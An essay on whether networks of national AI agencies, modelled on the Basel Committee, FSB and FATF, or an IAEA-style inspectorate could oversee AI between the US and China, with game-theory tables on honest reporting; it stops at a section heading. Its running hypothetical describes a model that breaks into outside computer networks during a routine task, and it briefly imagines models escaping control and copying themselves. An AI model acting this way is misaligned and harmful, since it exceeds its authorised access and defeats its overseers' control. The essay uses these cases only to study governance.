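# Can networks of national regulators oversee AI among rival states?

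## Regulator networks, inspectorates and the rivals in AI

A regulator network is a standing group of national agencies that agree common standards and review one another, with a small secretariat and no power to command members. Bank supervisors have worked this way since 1974, when the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee, and governments later created similar bodies for financial stability and against money laundering. Some writers now want national AI agencies to form a similar network. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies, presents the financial bodies and the agencies for nuclear power and civil aviation as possible models for AI. Other writers doubt that such a network could work between states competing to lead in AI, and would rather send inspectors.

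Suppose that a US government laboratory tests a new model from an American company and finds that the model, given a routine task, breaks into computer networks outside the test. The company holds the model back. A Chinese agency would want to know about the finding, because thieves might copy the model and use it against Chinese networks, and a Chinese developer with similar training methods may be only months away from building a model that behaves the same way. But a warning would also show Beijing how advanced the company's model is, and perhaps how the company built it. What would persuade the US laboratory to warn the Chinese agency?

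The United States and China are a hard case because they are strategic rivals, each treating the other's gains in a technology as a threat to its own security. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, write that both governments see AI as strategically important to national security and aim to lead in it. They call cooperation between the two "tentative and narrow", an admission that carries some weight because they favour governing AI through networks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing national security.

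### The three financial networks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) writes minimum standards for banks, especially for how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, including the US Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China. Each member sends a senior official with authority to commit the institution. The Committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. Under its *Charter*, the Committee's decisions have no legal force. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides the secretariat, and most of the secretariat's professional staff are on loan from the members.

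The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. It looks across banking, securities and insurance for weaknesses that could spread through the whole system, and it presses members to carry out the reforms the G20 has agreed. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, supervisors, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the committees that set standards, including the Basel Committee.

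The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in Paris, issues forty Recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It is a slightly loose example of a regulator network, because governments rather than agencies hold most of the seats. Treasury officials represented the United States at the plenary described in the US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). FATF (2026) also lists China as a member. The United States and China therefore already belong to all three bodies, so rivalry alone does not keep states out of a regulator network. Their membership does not show whether they would share useful information about AI while racing to develop it.

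Standards from these networks become law only through each country's own rule-making. The Basel Committee publishes a draft for comment, normally for 90 days, and adopts the final text by consensus. Each member then implements the standard at home by a date set by the Committee. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators write a regulation, while in the European Union the Parliament and the member states legislate. Countries without a seat often follow, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, although the Committee has neither a treaty nor legal personality. FATF's decisions also take effect through domestic law. Even when FATF has singled out a country as risky, American banks' duties come from US law, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*.

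A standard can lose most of its content when a country writes the rules to implement it. FATF wants authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, partly to meet that standard. The rules implementing the act then exempted American persons and companies formed in the United States, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). FATF could not stop this and could only record the gap when the United States came up for review.

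### One review, from questionnaire to report

In a peer review, officials from other members assess one member's rules and practice, mostly using material that member supplies. The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017) describes the FSB's procedure. A standing committee chooses a country and, after consulting it about the scope, one or two topics. The committee's chair then picks a team of three to five people, mostly officials from other members. Their home agencies pay their costs, and each person should expect to spend five or six weeks working full-time on the review.

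The questionnaire is the main source. The country has two months to answer it, and the team can request data, copies of laws and self-assessments at the same time. The team also consults IMF staff and may draw on academics and market sources. It then makes a short visit to meet the authorities.

The FSB's secretariat leads the drafting. The report runs to about fifteen pages and makes recommendations but gives no grades. The country sees the draft, corrects errors of fact and adds its comments, and its delegation may speak first when the committee discusses the report. The FSB's Plenary makes the final decision by consensus, but one country cannot block a report that a clear majority supports. It can only have its disagreement recorded in the text. The Plenary may remove highly market-sensitive information at the country's request, but not passages that are merely politically awkward. The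 FSB then publishes the report with a press release.

The whole process takes six to nine months. The FSB conducts about three country reviews a year, so each member is reviewed about once every eight years. That pace may suit bank regulation, but frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) replace their models within months. A review on this schedule would mostly describe how an agency had handled models no longer in use.

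FATF runs a more demanding version, the mutual evaluation. The country under review bears the burden of proving that its laws meet FATF's Recommendations and work in practice. Five or six assessors, drawn mainly from other members, receive its submission at least seven months before they visit. FATF also invites other members to report how well the country has cooperated with them, including any bad experiences. These reports are one of the few sources of evidence that the country does not control, although it can read and reply to them. During a three-week visit to Canada in November 2025, the assessors held more than 80 sessions and interviewed roughly 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026).

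FATF assessors visited the United States in March 2026. FATF's plenary adopted their report at its meeting of 28 to 30 October, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, and FATF published it on 1 December after a further check for quality and consistency. ABC Color reports that the United States was rated high or substantial on nine of the eleven measures of effectiveness and fully or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The assessors still objected to the severely weakened ownership rules and to the light regulation of lawyers, accountants and estate agents. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the report's description of these as "longstanding gaps". FATF gave the United States three years to close the main ones and placed it under enhanced follow-up, its closer form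 of monitoring.

So a network can publicly fault its most powerful member. But the example's limits matter just as much for AI. The ownership exemption was in a published rule that any competent lawyer in any country could have found, whereas the results of a test on an unreleased model are on a company's servers and in an agency's files.

### What an inspectorate does differently

An inspectorate sends its own staff to enter sites, take measurements and collect evidence, under a right of access that the inspected state has granted. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

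IAEA inspectors start from the state's own accounts of its nuclear material, much as peer reviewers start from a questionnaire. They then weigh and sample the material themselves, and install cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. FSB reviewers do nothing comparable. If a review needs confidential information about a firm, the national authorities collect it under FSB procedure and hand it over as far as national law permits, in some cases only with the firm's consent. In the case of the American model, everything the other members learned about the company would have come through the agency whose candour is in question.

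Both arrangements leave the state some power to refuse. A country under FSB review decides whether the visitors may meet firms. A country under FATF evaluation may redact documents. If it misses its deadlines, FATF's president may write to the responsible minister, or the assessors may finish the report with the information they have. A state with a full IAEA safeguards agreement may reject a particular inspector, but refusing inspection altogether breaks the agreement, and repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

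Neither the United States nor China has accepted the IAEA's full inspection regime. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they admit its inspectors only to civilian facilities they have offered for inspection. Kerry and colleagues list the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have called for a similar body for AI. Such a body would have to go further than the existing nuclear agreements with the United States and China, the two states that matter most.

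The two models also differ in what follows a bad finding. The FSB can escalate from a letter by its chair to a discussion in the Plenary and then to a public statement of concern. FATF can go further and put a country on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it. The IAEA's Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto sanctions, so an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would, like a peer review, only be able to publicise a breach by either of them, but it would have evidence gathered by its own staff.

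### The agencies that would be the members

Four governments or groups of governments have the bodies that a network for AI would most need, and their powers are very uneven.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and gave it a new brief. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office rather than to CAISI.

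Britain's AI Security Institute is in much the same position. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a large technical staff. It has tested many leading models before release with the developers' agreement, but no statute gives it a right of access or the power to block a model.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a true regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, through a technical interface or from the source code. It can require the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents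 to the Office. The act covers only models on the EU market, and it exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes.

China assigns regulation and technical exchanges to different bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates generative AI services under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. They can also order the company to suspend the service. The Measures do not cover a model that a company has built but not yet offered to the public in China, the stage at which the American model in the example caused alarm. The nearest Chinese counterpart to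 CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research institutes and universities that appeared in February 2025. It represents China in technical exchanges but does not regulate companies.

Because of this unevenness, an AI standard could not become law the way a Basel standard does. Officials who agree to a capital rule in Basel usually come from institutions that can write the rule at home, or at least supervise banks under it. CAISI and the British institute could agree to a testing standard but only ask developers to follow it, while the European and Chinese regulators could enforce one within the limits of their own statutes.

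No statute behind these bodies obliges them to warn a foreign agency either. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement protects its confidentiality. The Chinese Measures require officials to keep the state and commercial secrets they come across. CAISI also has a practical problem, since it would know about the dangerous model only because the company had given it access. A company that expected the results to reach Beijing could withdraw that access.

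## The case for overseeing AI as finance is overseen

Supporters of the financial model see the lack of any legal duty to warn as a reason to build a network. They argue that officials who do the same job in different countries often help one another without being required to, and that they move faster than diplomats negotiating a treaty.

### Officials who do the same job

The best-known version of this argument comes from the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*. In her account, states deal with each other through police investigators, financial regulators, judges and legislators, who exchange information with their counterparts abroad, as well as through presidents and foreign ministers. In an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, Slaughter (1997) described the state as "unbundling" into these parts. A bank supervisor with a question about a foreign bank can call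 that bank's supervisor without going through either country's foreign ministry.

Such a network pools information from its members, so each agency learns from more cases than it would meet at home. A code of good practice drawn from many countries also carries more authority than one agency's opinion, and national rules become more alike as agencies follow it. Slaughter finds this convergence even in networks that exist only to share information. According to getAbstract's summary of the book, members also get to know and trust each other. Slaughter concludes that governments could deliberately build on these networks to create "a genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions".

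She also draws on Kal Raustiala, another scholar of international law, who argues that governments can often reach deeper, more formal agreements once their rules have converged. On that view, American and Chinese testers could begin comparing methods before their governments agreed on an AI treaty, and the comparison might make a treaty easier to reach.

Suppose the American and Chinese testers had spent three years comparing ways to measure whether a model can break into a computer network. They would use the same terms for the same results, and each would have some idea of whether the other tends to exaggerate. When the American test turned up its alarming finding, the laboratory would know whom to call and could expect the Chinese side to understand the message. Two agencies whose staff had never met would have none of these advantages.

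The evidence that government networks can act quickly comes from finance. Carnegie (2000), a summary of a discussion of such networks, describes how the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury Secretary contacted their counterparts abroad during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 to coordinate a cut in interest rates. The Clinton administration bypassed the State Department's usual diplomatic offices. Slaughter adds that after the attacks of September 2001, financial regulators in several countries worked together to find and freeze terrorists' assets. She considers that work as important as the military cooperation that drew public attention.

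Both cases show officials acting quickly, but neither required much trust between rivals. Everyone can see whether a central bank has cut its interest rate. The regulators who froze assets were pursuing a common enemy, so none gave up an advantage over the others by helping. By contrast, the Chinese agency could not check the finding about the American model and could benefit from it.

Kerry and colleagues apply the argument about speed to AI. They want many overlapping networks because they think that AI changes too fast for any single body and that some efforts will fail while others succeed. They point to the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on standards from a loose set of organisations. But they expect the deepest cooperation among countries that are already economic and military allies, and less common ground in larger groups. A network of allies could do much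 useful work on testing without including China.

### Two appeals from inside the financial system

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, recommended finance as an example for other fields. Prakash (2024), in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, quotes him as calling the coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" and suggesting that AI could draw on the experience "to a certain extent". He offered no design. Newspapers reported that he wanted financial regulation to serve as a "blueprint" for AI, a word the reporters chose.

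His remarks came from an interview with the Financial Times (2024), which credits supervisors with keeping the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars. He headed the body he was holding up as an example, yet in the same interview he warned about geopolitics, saying that governments were finding common agreements "more and more difficult" to reach.

Three months later, Hernández de Cos (2024) returned to AI in a speech, *Managing AI in banking*. He warned that nobody had yet seen how these models perform over a full financial cycle and that they could amplify a future banking crisis. He thought supervisors could manage the problem if they adapted and worked together. This is plausible because supervisors already have authority over the banks that would use the models, but we can learn much less from it about overseeing the companies that build them.

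Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, raised a different doubt. He told Verdict that financial regulators had acted mainly to protect an existing system from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, whereas governments want both to control AI and to gain from it. Muru was talking about economic benefits, but his point applies more strongly to rival states, because a government that restricts AI may think it is giving up a decisive technology, while one that tells its banks to hold more capital usually does not.

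Gabriela Ramos, formerly the OECD's chief of staff and its envoy to the G20's preparatory talks, argues that governments can create international bodies quickly when they want to. Her examples, in an October 2026 article for IPS Journal published after the UN Security Council had met to discuss existential risks from AI, include the International Energy Agency, which governments set up after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and FATF, which they set up in 1989. She writes that they began with the problem and asked what a new body had to do, instead of waiting for a perfect institutional fit, and she wants them to do the same for AI.

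Ramos asks for more than a forum for regulators. She builds on a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for the most advanced models. She would add compulsory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism. She also wants an independent technical body modelled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. That body prepares an assessment of each country, which the members approve by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot block its own report. Countries may keep different laws as long as they achieve comparable results.

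Two points in her article raise difficulties for her case. She praises the OECD for bringing countries together on corporate tax, including through a minimum rate of 15 per cent, but also reports that President Trump withdrew the United States from that deal as soon as he returned to office. Governments may create a body quickly and still lose its most powerful member. She also thinks the Basel Committee works because its members have roughly the same mandate and responsibilities, and she sees no equivalent group of officials for AI.

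### A stability board, and a separate track for the two rivals

*The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled directly on the FSB. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was running another, Inflection AI, when the essay appeared. National regulators and international standard-setters would support the board with expertise. The board would look for weaknesses that could let an AI accident or attack spread, and would coordinate the response when one occurred.

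The Board would also deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as financial authorities give special attention to banks whose failure could bring down others. If someone published an extremely dangerous model online, the Board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. This power goes well beyond Bremmer and Suleyman's financial example. A Board that could command its members would no longer be a network of regulators, and states would have to agree to give it that authority.

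The best-known claim for the model comes from Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy. Its companion document, *Technoprudentialism* (2023), describes financial bodies as operating "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises how important a public good stability is. Eurasia Group hopes that AI governance would do the same. In *The AI power paradox*, a talk with the same title as the essay, Bremmer (2023) argues that Americans, Chinese and Europeans work together in the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF despite their conflicts because a financial collapse would spread to all of them.

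This explanation depends entirely on a shared interest. Governments keep their quarrels out of financial stability because they expect to lose from a crisis, so a new board for AI would stay out of geopolitical disputes only if Washington and Beijing saw AI as a similar shared danger. Bremmer and Suleyman say that both governments instead treat AI as a zero-sum game and fear the other side's lead more than any danger from the technology itself.

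Bremmer and Suleyman therefore do not ask the Board to manage the rivalry. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets out a separate regime for the United States, China and their largest technology companies, along with a scientific panel to establish basic facts about AI. The regime for the two powers would borrow from Cold War arms control, monitoring and verifying the most important inputs to AI, such as advanced chips and data centres. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that a third party might police it. Bremmer thought this the hardest of the three regimes to set up, and noted that the two countries were not then holding high-level defence talks.

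So the paper that made the boldest claim about finance did not rely on a financial-style body to restrain an AI race. Its division of labour between the Board and arms-control talks makes sense when terrorists or criminals misuse a model, since neither government wants that. It does not work for the American finding, which is both a warning of a possible accident and evidence about who is winning. The laboratory could not report the safety information to the Board without also revealing the competitive information meant for the arms-control talks.

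### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a body that would rely on trade as well as professional ties. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries and leave each country to supervise its own companies. They take the idea from FATF and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, which also audit how well states oversee an industry.

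Under the scheme, the leading AI regulators would first help other countries set up similar agencies and work towards minimum standards. A group of states would then create the IAIO to write those standards down. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players would be enough to begin.

Each participating country would turn the standards into domestic law, and Trager and colleagues sketch a system with three kinds of licence:

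- A developer would need a licence to build or release any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. Regulators would adjust the figure as methods improved.
- The company itself would need a licence to train models on that scale, and would have to show that its systems were secure.
- Large data centres, perhaps those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need one too. They would have to account for their chips and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

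The IAIO would then check whether a country had adopted the standards and whether its agency could reliably enforce them, much as FATF's assessors do. A country that passed would receive a certificate.

The other members would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of products that contain its AI. A phone maker that built the country's model into its handsets, for example, could not sell them in the certified markets. Members could also stop exporting advanced chips to the country. This is a little like aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's safety oversight falls below the international standard.

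In a stricter version, a country would have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a government that did nothing would put its own trade at risk. Governments that wanted to spare the offender would have to join together to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left, because others might follow. Whether the threat could bind the United States or China depends on what makes exclusion work in finance.

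Trager and colleagues offer some evidence for the general approach. The share of countries in compliance with FATF's Recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. The FATF figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a country can comply on paper while criminals launder as much money as before. Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

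The proposal to certify countries would also help protect companies' secrets. International staff who examined the most advanced companies would probably learn how they build their models, and that knowledge could leak to rivals. If national agencies examine the companies, they can act as a "firewall" and pass on only what the IAIO needs. The US government could therefore join without opening American developers to foreign inspectors.

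Under the proposal, a state could send a warning through the firewall by recommending a standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reason for it, much as governments give intelligence to the IAEA without revealing how they obtained it. In the American case, the laboratory might recommend that every country test new models for break-ins during routine tasks. A Chinese developer could run the test and catch the fault, while Beijing would learn little about the American model. Trager and colleagues accept that a recommendation without reasons may persuade fewer people. A Chinese official might also suspect the Americans of trying to slow Chinese developers with needless tests.

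The IAIO's restriction to civilian AI matters especially for rivals. It would leave out systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager's group thinks this makes agreement easier, and in 2023 private companies were building most of the leading models. But Bremmer and Suleyman observe that the same systems can drive cars and tanks, so a government may want to protect a civilian model for military reasons.

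The other limit is political. Trager and colleagues say the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear energy or aviation. All the nuclear-weapon states wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, which made the IAEA easier to govern. With AI, a powerful state might try to use the new organisation to learn what a rival's companies could do. The group suggests reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA's Board does for nuclear technology. That might keep the United States and China involved, but their interests would still differ.

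### The argument from common danger

All of these proposals are more plausible if the two powers fear the same thing, as they do in banking. When a large bank fails, lenders in other countries lose money and may fail too. Supervisors abroad therefore want early warning, and the home supervisor will want the same from them when one of their banks is in trouble.

Some AI failures would also cross borders, whichever country was at fault. A model that escaped its developer's control could copy itself onto computers anywhere, and a pathogen that terrorists designed with a model could spread from one country to others. Bremmer and Suleyman think the threat of uncontrolled, self-replicating systems would give the United States and China strong reasons to coordinate. Trager and colleagues write that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing global catastrophes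 and in denying smaller actors the means to threaten them.

The case is stronger if, as Bremmer and Suleyman argue, a single failure by the least careful AI developer could cause disaster, whereas success on climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The United States could not then make itself safe just by making American models safe. It would also need Chinese developers to avoid the worst mistakes, and a warning that helped them do so would protect Americans too. The laboratory could therefore share the warning out of self-interest, without any goodwill towards China.

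The half of the argument about terrorism is easier to make. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that the United States and China cooperate to limit how far open-source models can teach users to make chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese agency that found a published model could teach this would lose little by telling its American counterpart, because anyone can already download the model and test it.

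Warning a rival about an unreleased model is harder, because the most helpful details are also the ones the rival would most like to have. A government gains from giving a warning only if the harm it avoids for itself outweighs the advantage it gives away. In banking that advantage is usually small, since knowing that a foreign bank is short of capital does not help a rival build better weapons. In AI it could be large, so a shared danger does not guarantee that a warning is worth giving.

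Governments can change how they weigh the danger of AI against the risk of losing the race. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman judged that both rival governments feared losing more. In October 2026 Ramos wrote in IPS Journal that the two governments were reportedly working on an emergency mechanism, which suggests that they now see at least some accidents as a shared problem.

### What must be true for the case to hold

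Each government would have to fear an accident in the other country enough to give up some advantage to prevent it. Even if their scientists agree that the danger is real, the officials who approve the warning must also believe that it makes their own country safer, after allowing for what the rival will learn from it.

Regulators must also be able to share a useful warning without revealing the secrets around it. This seems likely for some findings, such as a new test that any developer could run, and unlikely for others, such as a flaw caused by a secret training method. The more often regulators can do this, the more a network could achieve between rival states without sending inspectors into companies.

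The warning also needs a suitable recipient. Slaughter's argument assumes that officials in different countries do the same job, and Ramos is right that AI has few such officials, given the mismatch between CAISI and the Chinese bodies. Testers could still build a useful network among themselves, but their governments would need to act on what the testers learned.

A network can work only if rival governments let their officials talk to each other. Slaughter acknowledges that officials in networks remain responsible to their national constituencies for what they do abroad as well as at home. If an American tester's superiors forbade a call to a Chinese tester, years of good relations between the two would not help.

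Finally, each side must have reason to believe what the other tells it. The firewall protects a company's secrets by letting only the national agency see inside the company, but this also prevents anyone else from checking whether the agency has reported honestly. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to the outside firm that checks a lift. He said a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Critics of the financial model think national agencies would be in the owner's position and protect their own countries' developers.

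## The case that agencies will protect their own developers

The owner of a faulty lift may keep quiet because repairs are expensive. A national AI agency may have a stronger reason, since its government may believe that an honest report would help a rival win a race. Sceptics therefore expect agencies to shield their developers, which means withholding, softening or delaying information about a domestic firm to protect the firm or the country's lead. Their argument has four premises:

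1. A regulator network works when its members want the same outcome.
2. In a race, an honest report costs the state that makes it and helps its rival.
3. Agencies answer to their governments.
4. The other members of a network cannot check what an agency tells them.

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a response to Slaughter, the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that national laws and politics tie regulators to interests at home, so they cannot pursue the best policy for the world as a whole. His evidence comes from finance and competition law. When a proposed standard would hurt some countries more than others, he argues, regulators usually lack the authority to offer the losers something in another field, so they weaken the standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer. A regulator under pressure from its own banks may later depart from the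 standard, and the network has no good way to detect or punish this.

Verdier tested the argument on three networks that other scholars considered successful. The Basel Committee's first capital accord raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it. Securities regulators in developed markets helped each other pursue fraud, but had much more trouble with offshore financial centres, many of which attract business through lax and secretive rules. Competition authorities reduced delays and inconsistencies in their reviews of international mergers. Verdier concludes that networks do well where states' interests converge and badly where someone has to accept a loss or enforce a rule.

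David Zaring, a legal scholar who defends networks, answered in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that Verdier held them to an unrealistic standard. States ignore treaties too, and large treaty bodies are often slow and inactive. Zaring wanted to know whether networks fail more often than the alternatives. But he conceded that "they do not work when we would most like them to work". His example was the financial crisis then under way, in which the Basel Committee did very little and governments coordinated through the G20.

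Verdier replied in *Response to D. Zaring* (2009) that the useful question is which institution suits which problem. He wrote that networks are good at coordination, but that many subjects that look technical involve many disputes over who pays and who complies. Testing AI models also looks technical, so it helps to separate the parts that need only coordination from the parts that need enforcement.

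### Choosing a common test

Suppose American and Chinese testers want to compare results on whether models can break into computer networks. They can record the results in format A or B, but results in different formats can't be compared. In the table, the first number in each cell is the benefit to the United States and the second is the benefit to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
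|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses format B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China uses format A, the United States gets 3 points by using it too and nothing by using format B. Once both countries use the same format, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A network with no power over its members can solve it, because each member only needs to know what the others will do.

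Talking can make a large difference in such cases. Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017) describe villagers whose hunt succeeds only if all of them join. Each villager privately knows how much of a burden hunting would be for him, and for a few the burden may outweigh the benefit. If they cannot talk, nobody hunts, because each doubts that all the others will. If they first announce yes or no, they can hunt whenever everyone says yes, and no villager gains by lying.

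Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, objects that Verdier demands too much agreement between members. Suppose American laboratories already use format A and Chinese laboratories use format B, so each country gets 3 points if both use its own format and 2 if both use the other's. Each side will argue for its own format and may bluff about its willingness to switch. But each would rather adopt the rival's format than be unable to compare results, so an agreement on either format would last.

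The US Securities and Exchange Commission behaved in much this way over accounting rules. According to Ahdieh, it resisted the International Financial Reporting Standards for years, then gradually accepted them as they looked more likely to dominate the market. A network helps members through such disputes because regulators who meet often can judge which demands the others will drop and see which standard most members are moving towards.

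Ahdieh takes the idea of coordination from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wanted to understand how the Cold War might be kept from turning into open war. Schelling saw coordination even between armies at war, such as their decision not to use chemical weapons in the Second World War. By that standard, American and Chinese agencies could agree on a testing format even if they distrusted each other about almost everything else.

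Ahdieh rightly objects that a network's members do not have to want the same outcome, as long as each prefers agreement to disagreement. But Ahdieh also accepts that a conflict can be severe enough to give each side a reason to break an agreement whatever the other does. In that case, knowing what the other side will do does not help, and something has to change what each side gains or loses.

### Reporting on one's own developer

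Once the two agencies have agreed on a test, each has to decide whether to report the results honestly. Suppose the state that receives an honest report gains 3 points, because it can prepare for the danger. The state that gives the report loses 2 points, because its rival learns how advanced the developer is. A state that shields its developer avoids this loss.

| | China reports honestly | China shields |
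|---|---|---|
| **US reports honestly** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **US shields** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both countries prefer mutual honesty, which gives them 1 point each, to mutual shielding, which gives them nothing. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by shielding whatever the other does. If China reports honestly, the United States gets 3 points by shielding and 1 by reporting. If China shields, the United States gets nothing by shielding and loses 2 points by reporting. Ahdieh gives an example from finance, where a securities regulator might promise to exchange information, receive the other side's data and then fail to send its own.

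The table leaves out the protection that a country gains when its warning prevents an accident abroad. If that protection were worth 1.5 points to the United States, its net loss from reporting would fall from 2 points to half a point, and the dilemma would remain. If the laboratory could also remove most of the details that reveal the model's capabilities, so that the warning gave away only 1 point instead of 2, the United States would gain half a point by warning China, even if China never sent a warning in return.

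Trager and colleagues try to separate safety from capability in this way by proposing that a state recommend a test without giving its reasons. In the model, this separation works whenever it makes the harm from giving a warning smaller than the protection the warning provides, even if it doesn't protect every secret. But some safety topics reveal much more about a developer than others, and removing the revealing parts of a warning may also make it less protective.

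Another objection is that agencies in a network deal with each other repeatedly. Ahdieh cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that players can escape a prisoner's dilemma when each can credibly threaten to retaliate later. Suppose both countries report honestly until one catches the other shielding, after which neither reports again. A country that stays honest gets 1 point in every round, while one that shields gets 3 points once and nothing afterwards.

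Whether a government gains more from honesty than from shielding depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose a point in each round is worth *d* times as much as a point in the round before, where *d* is less than 1. Permanent honesty is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). Shielding is worth 3, so honesty is at least as good when *d* is two-thirds or more.

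The calculation so far assumes that peers catch every false report. If they catch only a share *q* of them, a government does better by reporting honestly when *d* is at least 2/(2 + *q*). That threshold is 0.8 if peers catch half of all false reports and about 0.95 if they catch one in ten. If they catch none, any government that values the future less than the present will shield its developers.

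Repeated dealing therefore rewards honesty only if peers can sometimes find out they have been misled, and only if governments expect the relationship to last. A government that thinks AI will settle the contest with its rival within a few years will put little weight on the warnings it might receive after that. Ahdieh points out that banking authorities in Belgium, France and Luxembourg worked together successfully when the bank Dexia failed in 2008, although their situation somewhat resembled a prisoner's dilemma. But those countries were close partners that expected to share a currency and a market for decades.

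### When honest reports raise the danger

In the reporting table, both countries are better off if both tell the truth. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a less encouraging result about information on capability. In their model, teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its system avoids causing a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing.

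In the simplest case, two teams care only about winning, and each gets nothing if the other wins. If each knows how skilled the other is, the team that is behind will give up all its safety if that lets it overtake. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

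If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5 when the other does the same, and the chance of disaster falls to one-half. The race is safer because neither team knows that the contest is close enough to justify cutting all its safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and others' capabilities.

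In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a similar race and found that such information can raise or lower the risk. Rivals who learn that they are close may cut safety to get ahead, but if they learn that they are far apart, they have less reason to rush, because the leader can be careful without losing the race. The first model contains both effects too, since a leader who knows it is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8.

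These findings concern reports about capability, and they do not show that sharing a safety method or a warning is dangerous. But an agency that wants to shield its developers could use them as a respectable excuse. An American official who refused to tell Beijing about the model that broke into outside networks could say, perhaps sincerely, that the warning would show how close the race was and make both sides less careful.

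### How much survives when agencies talk

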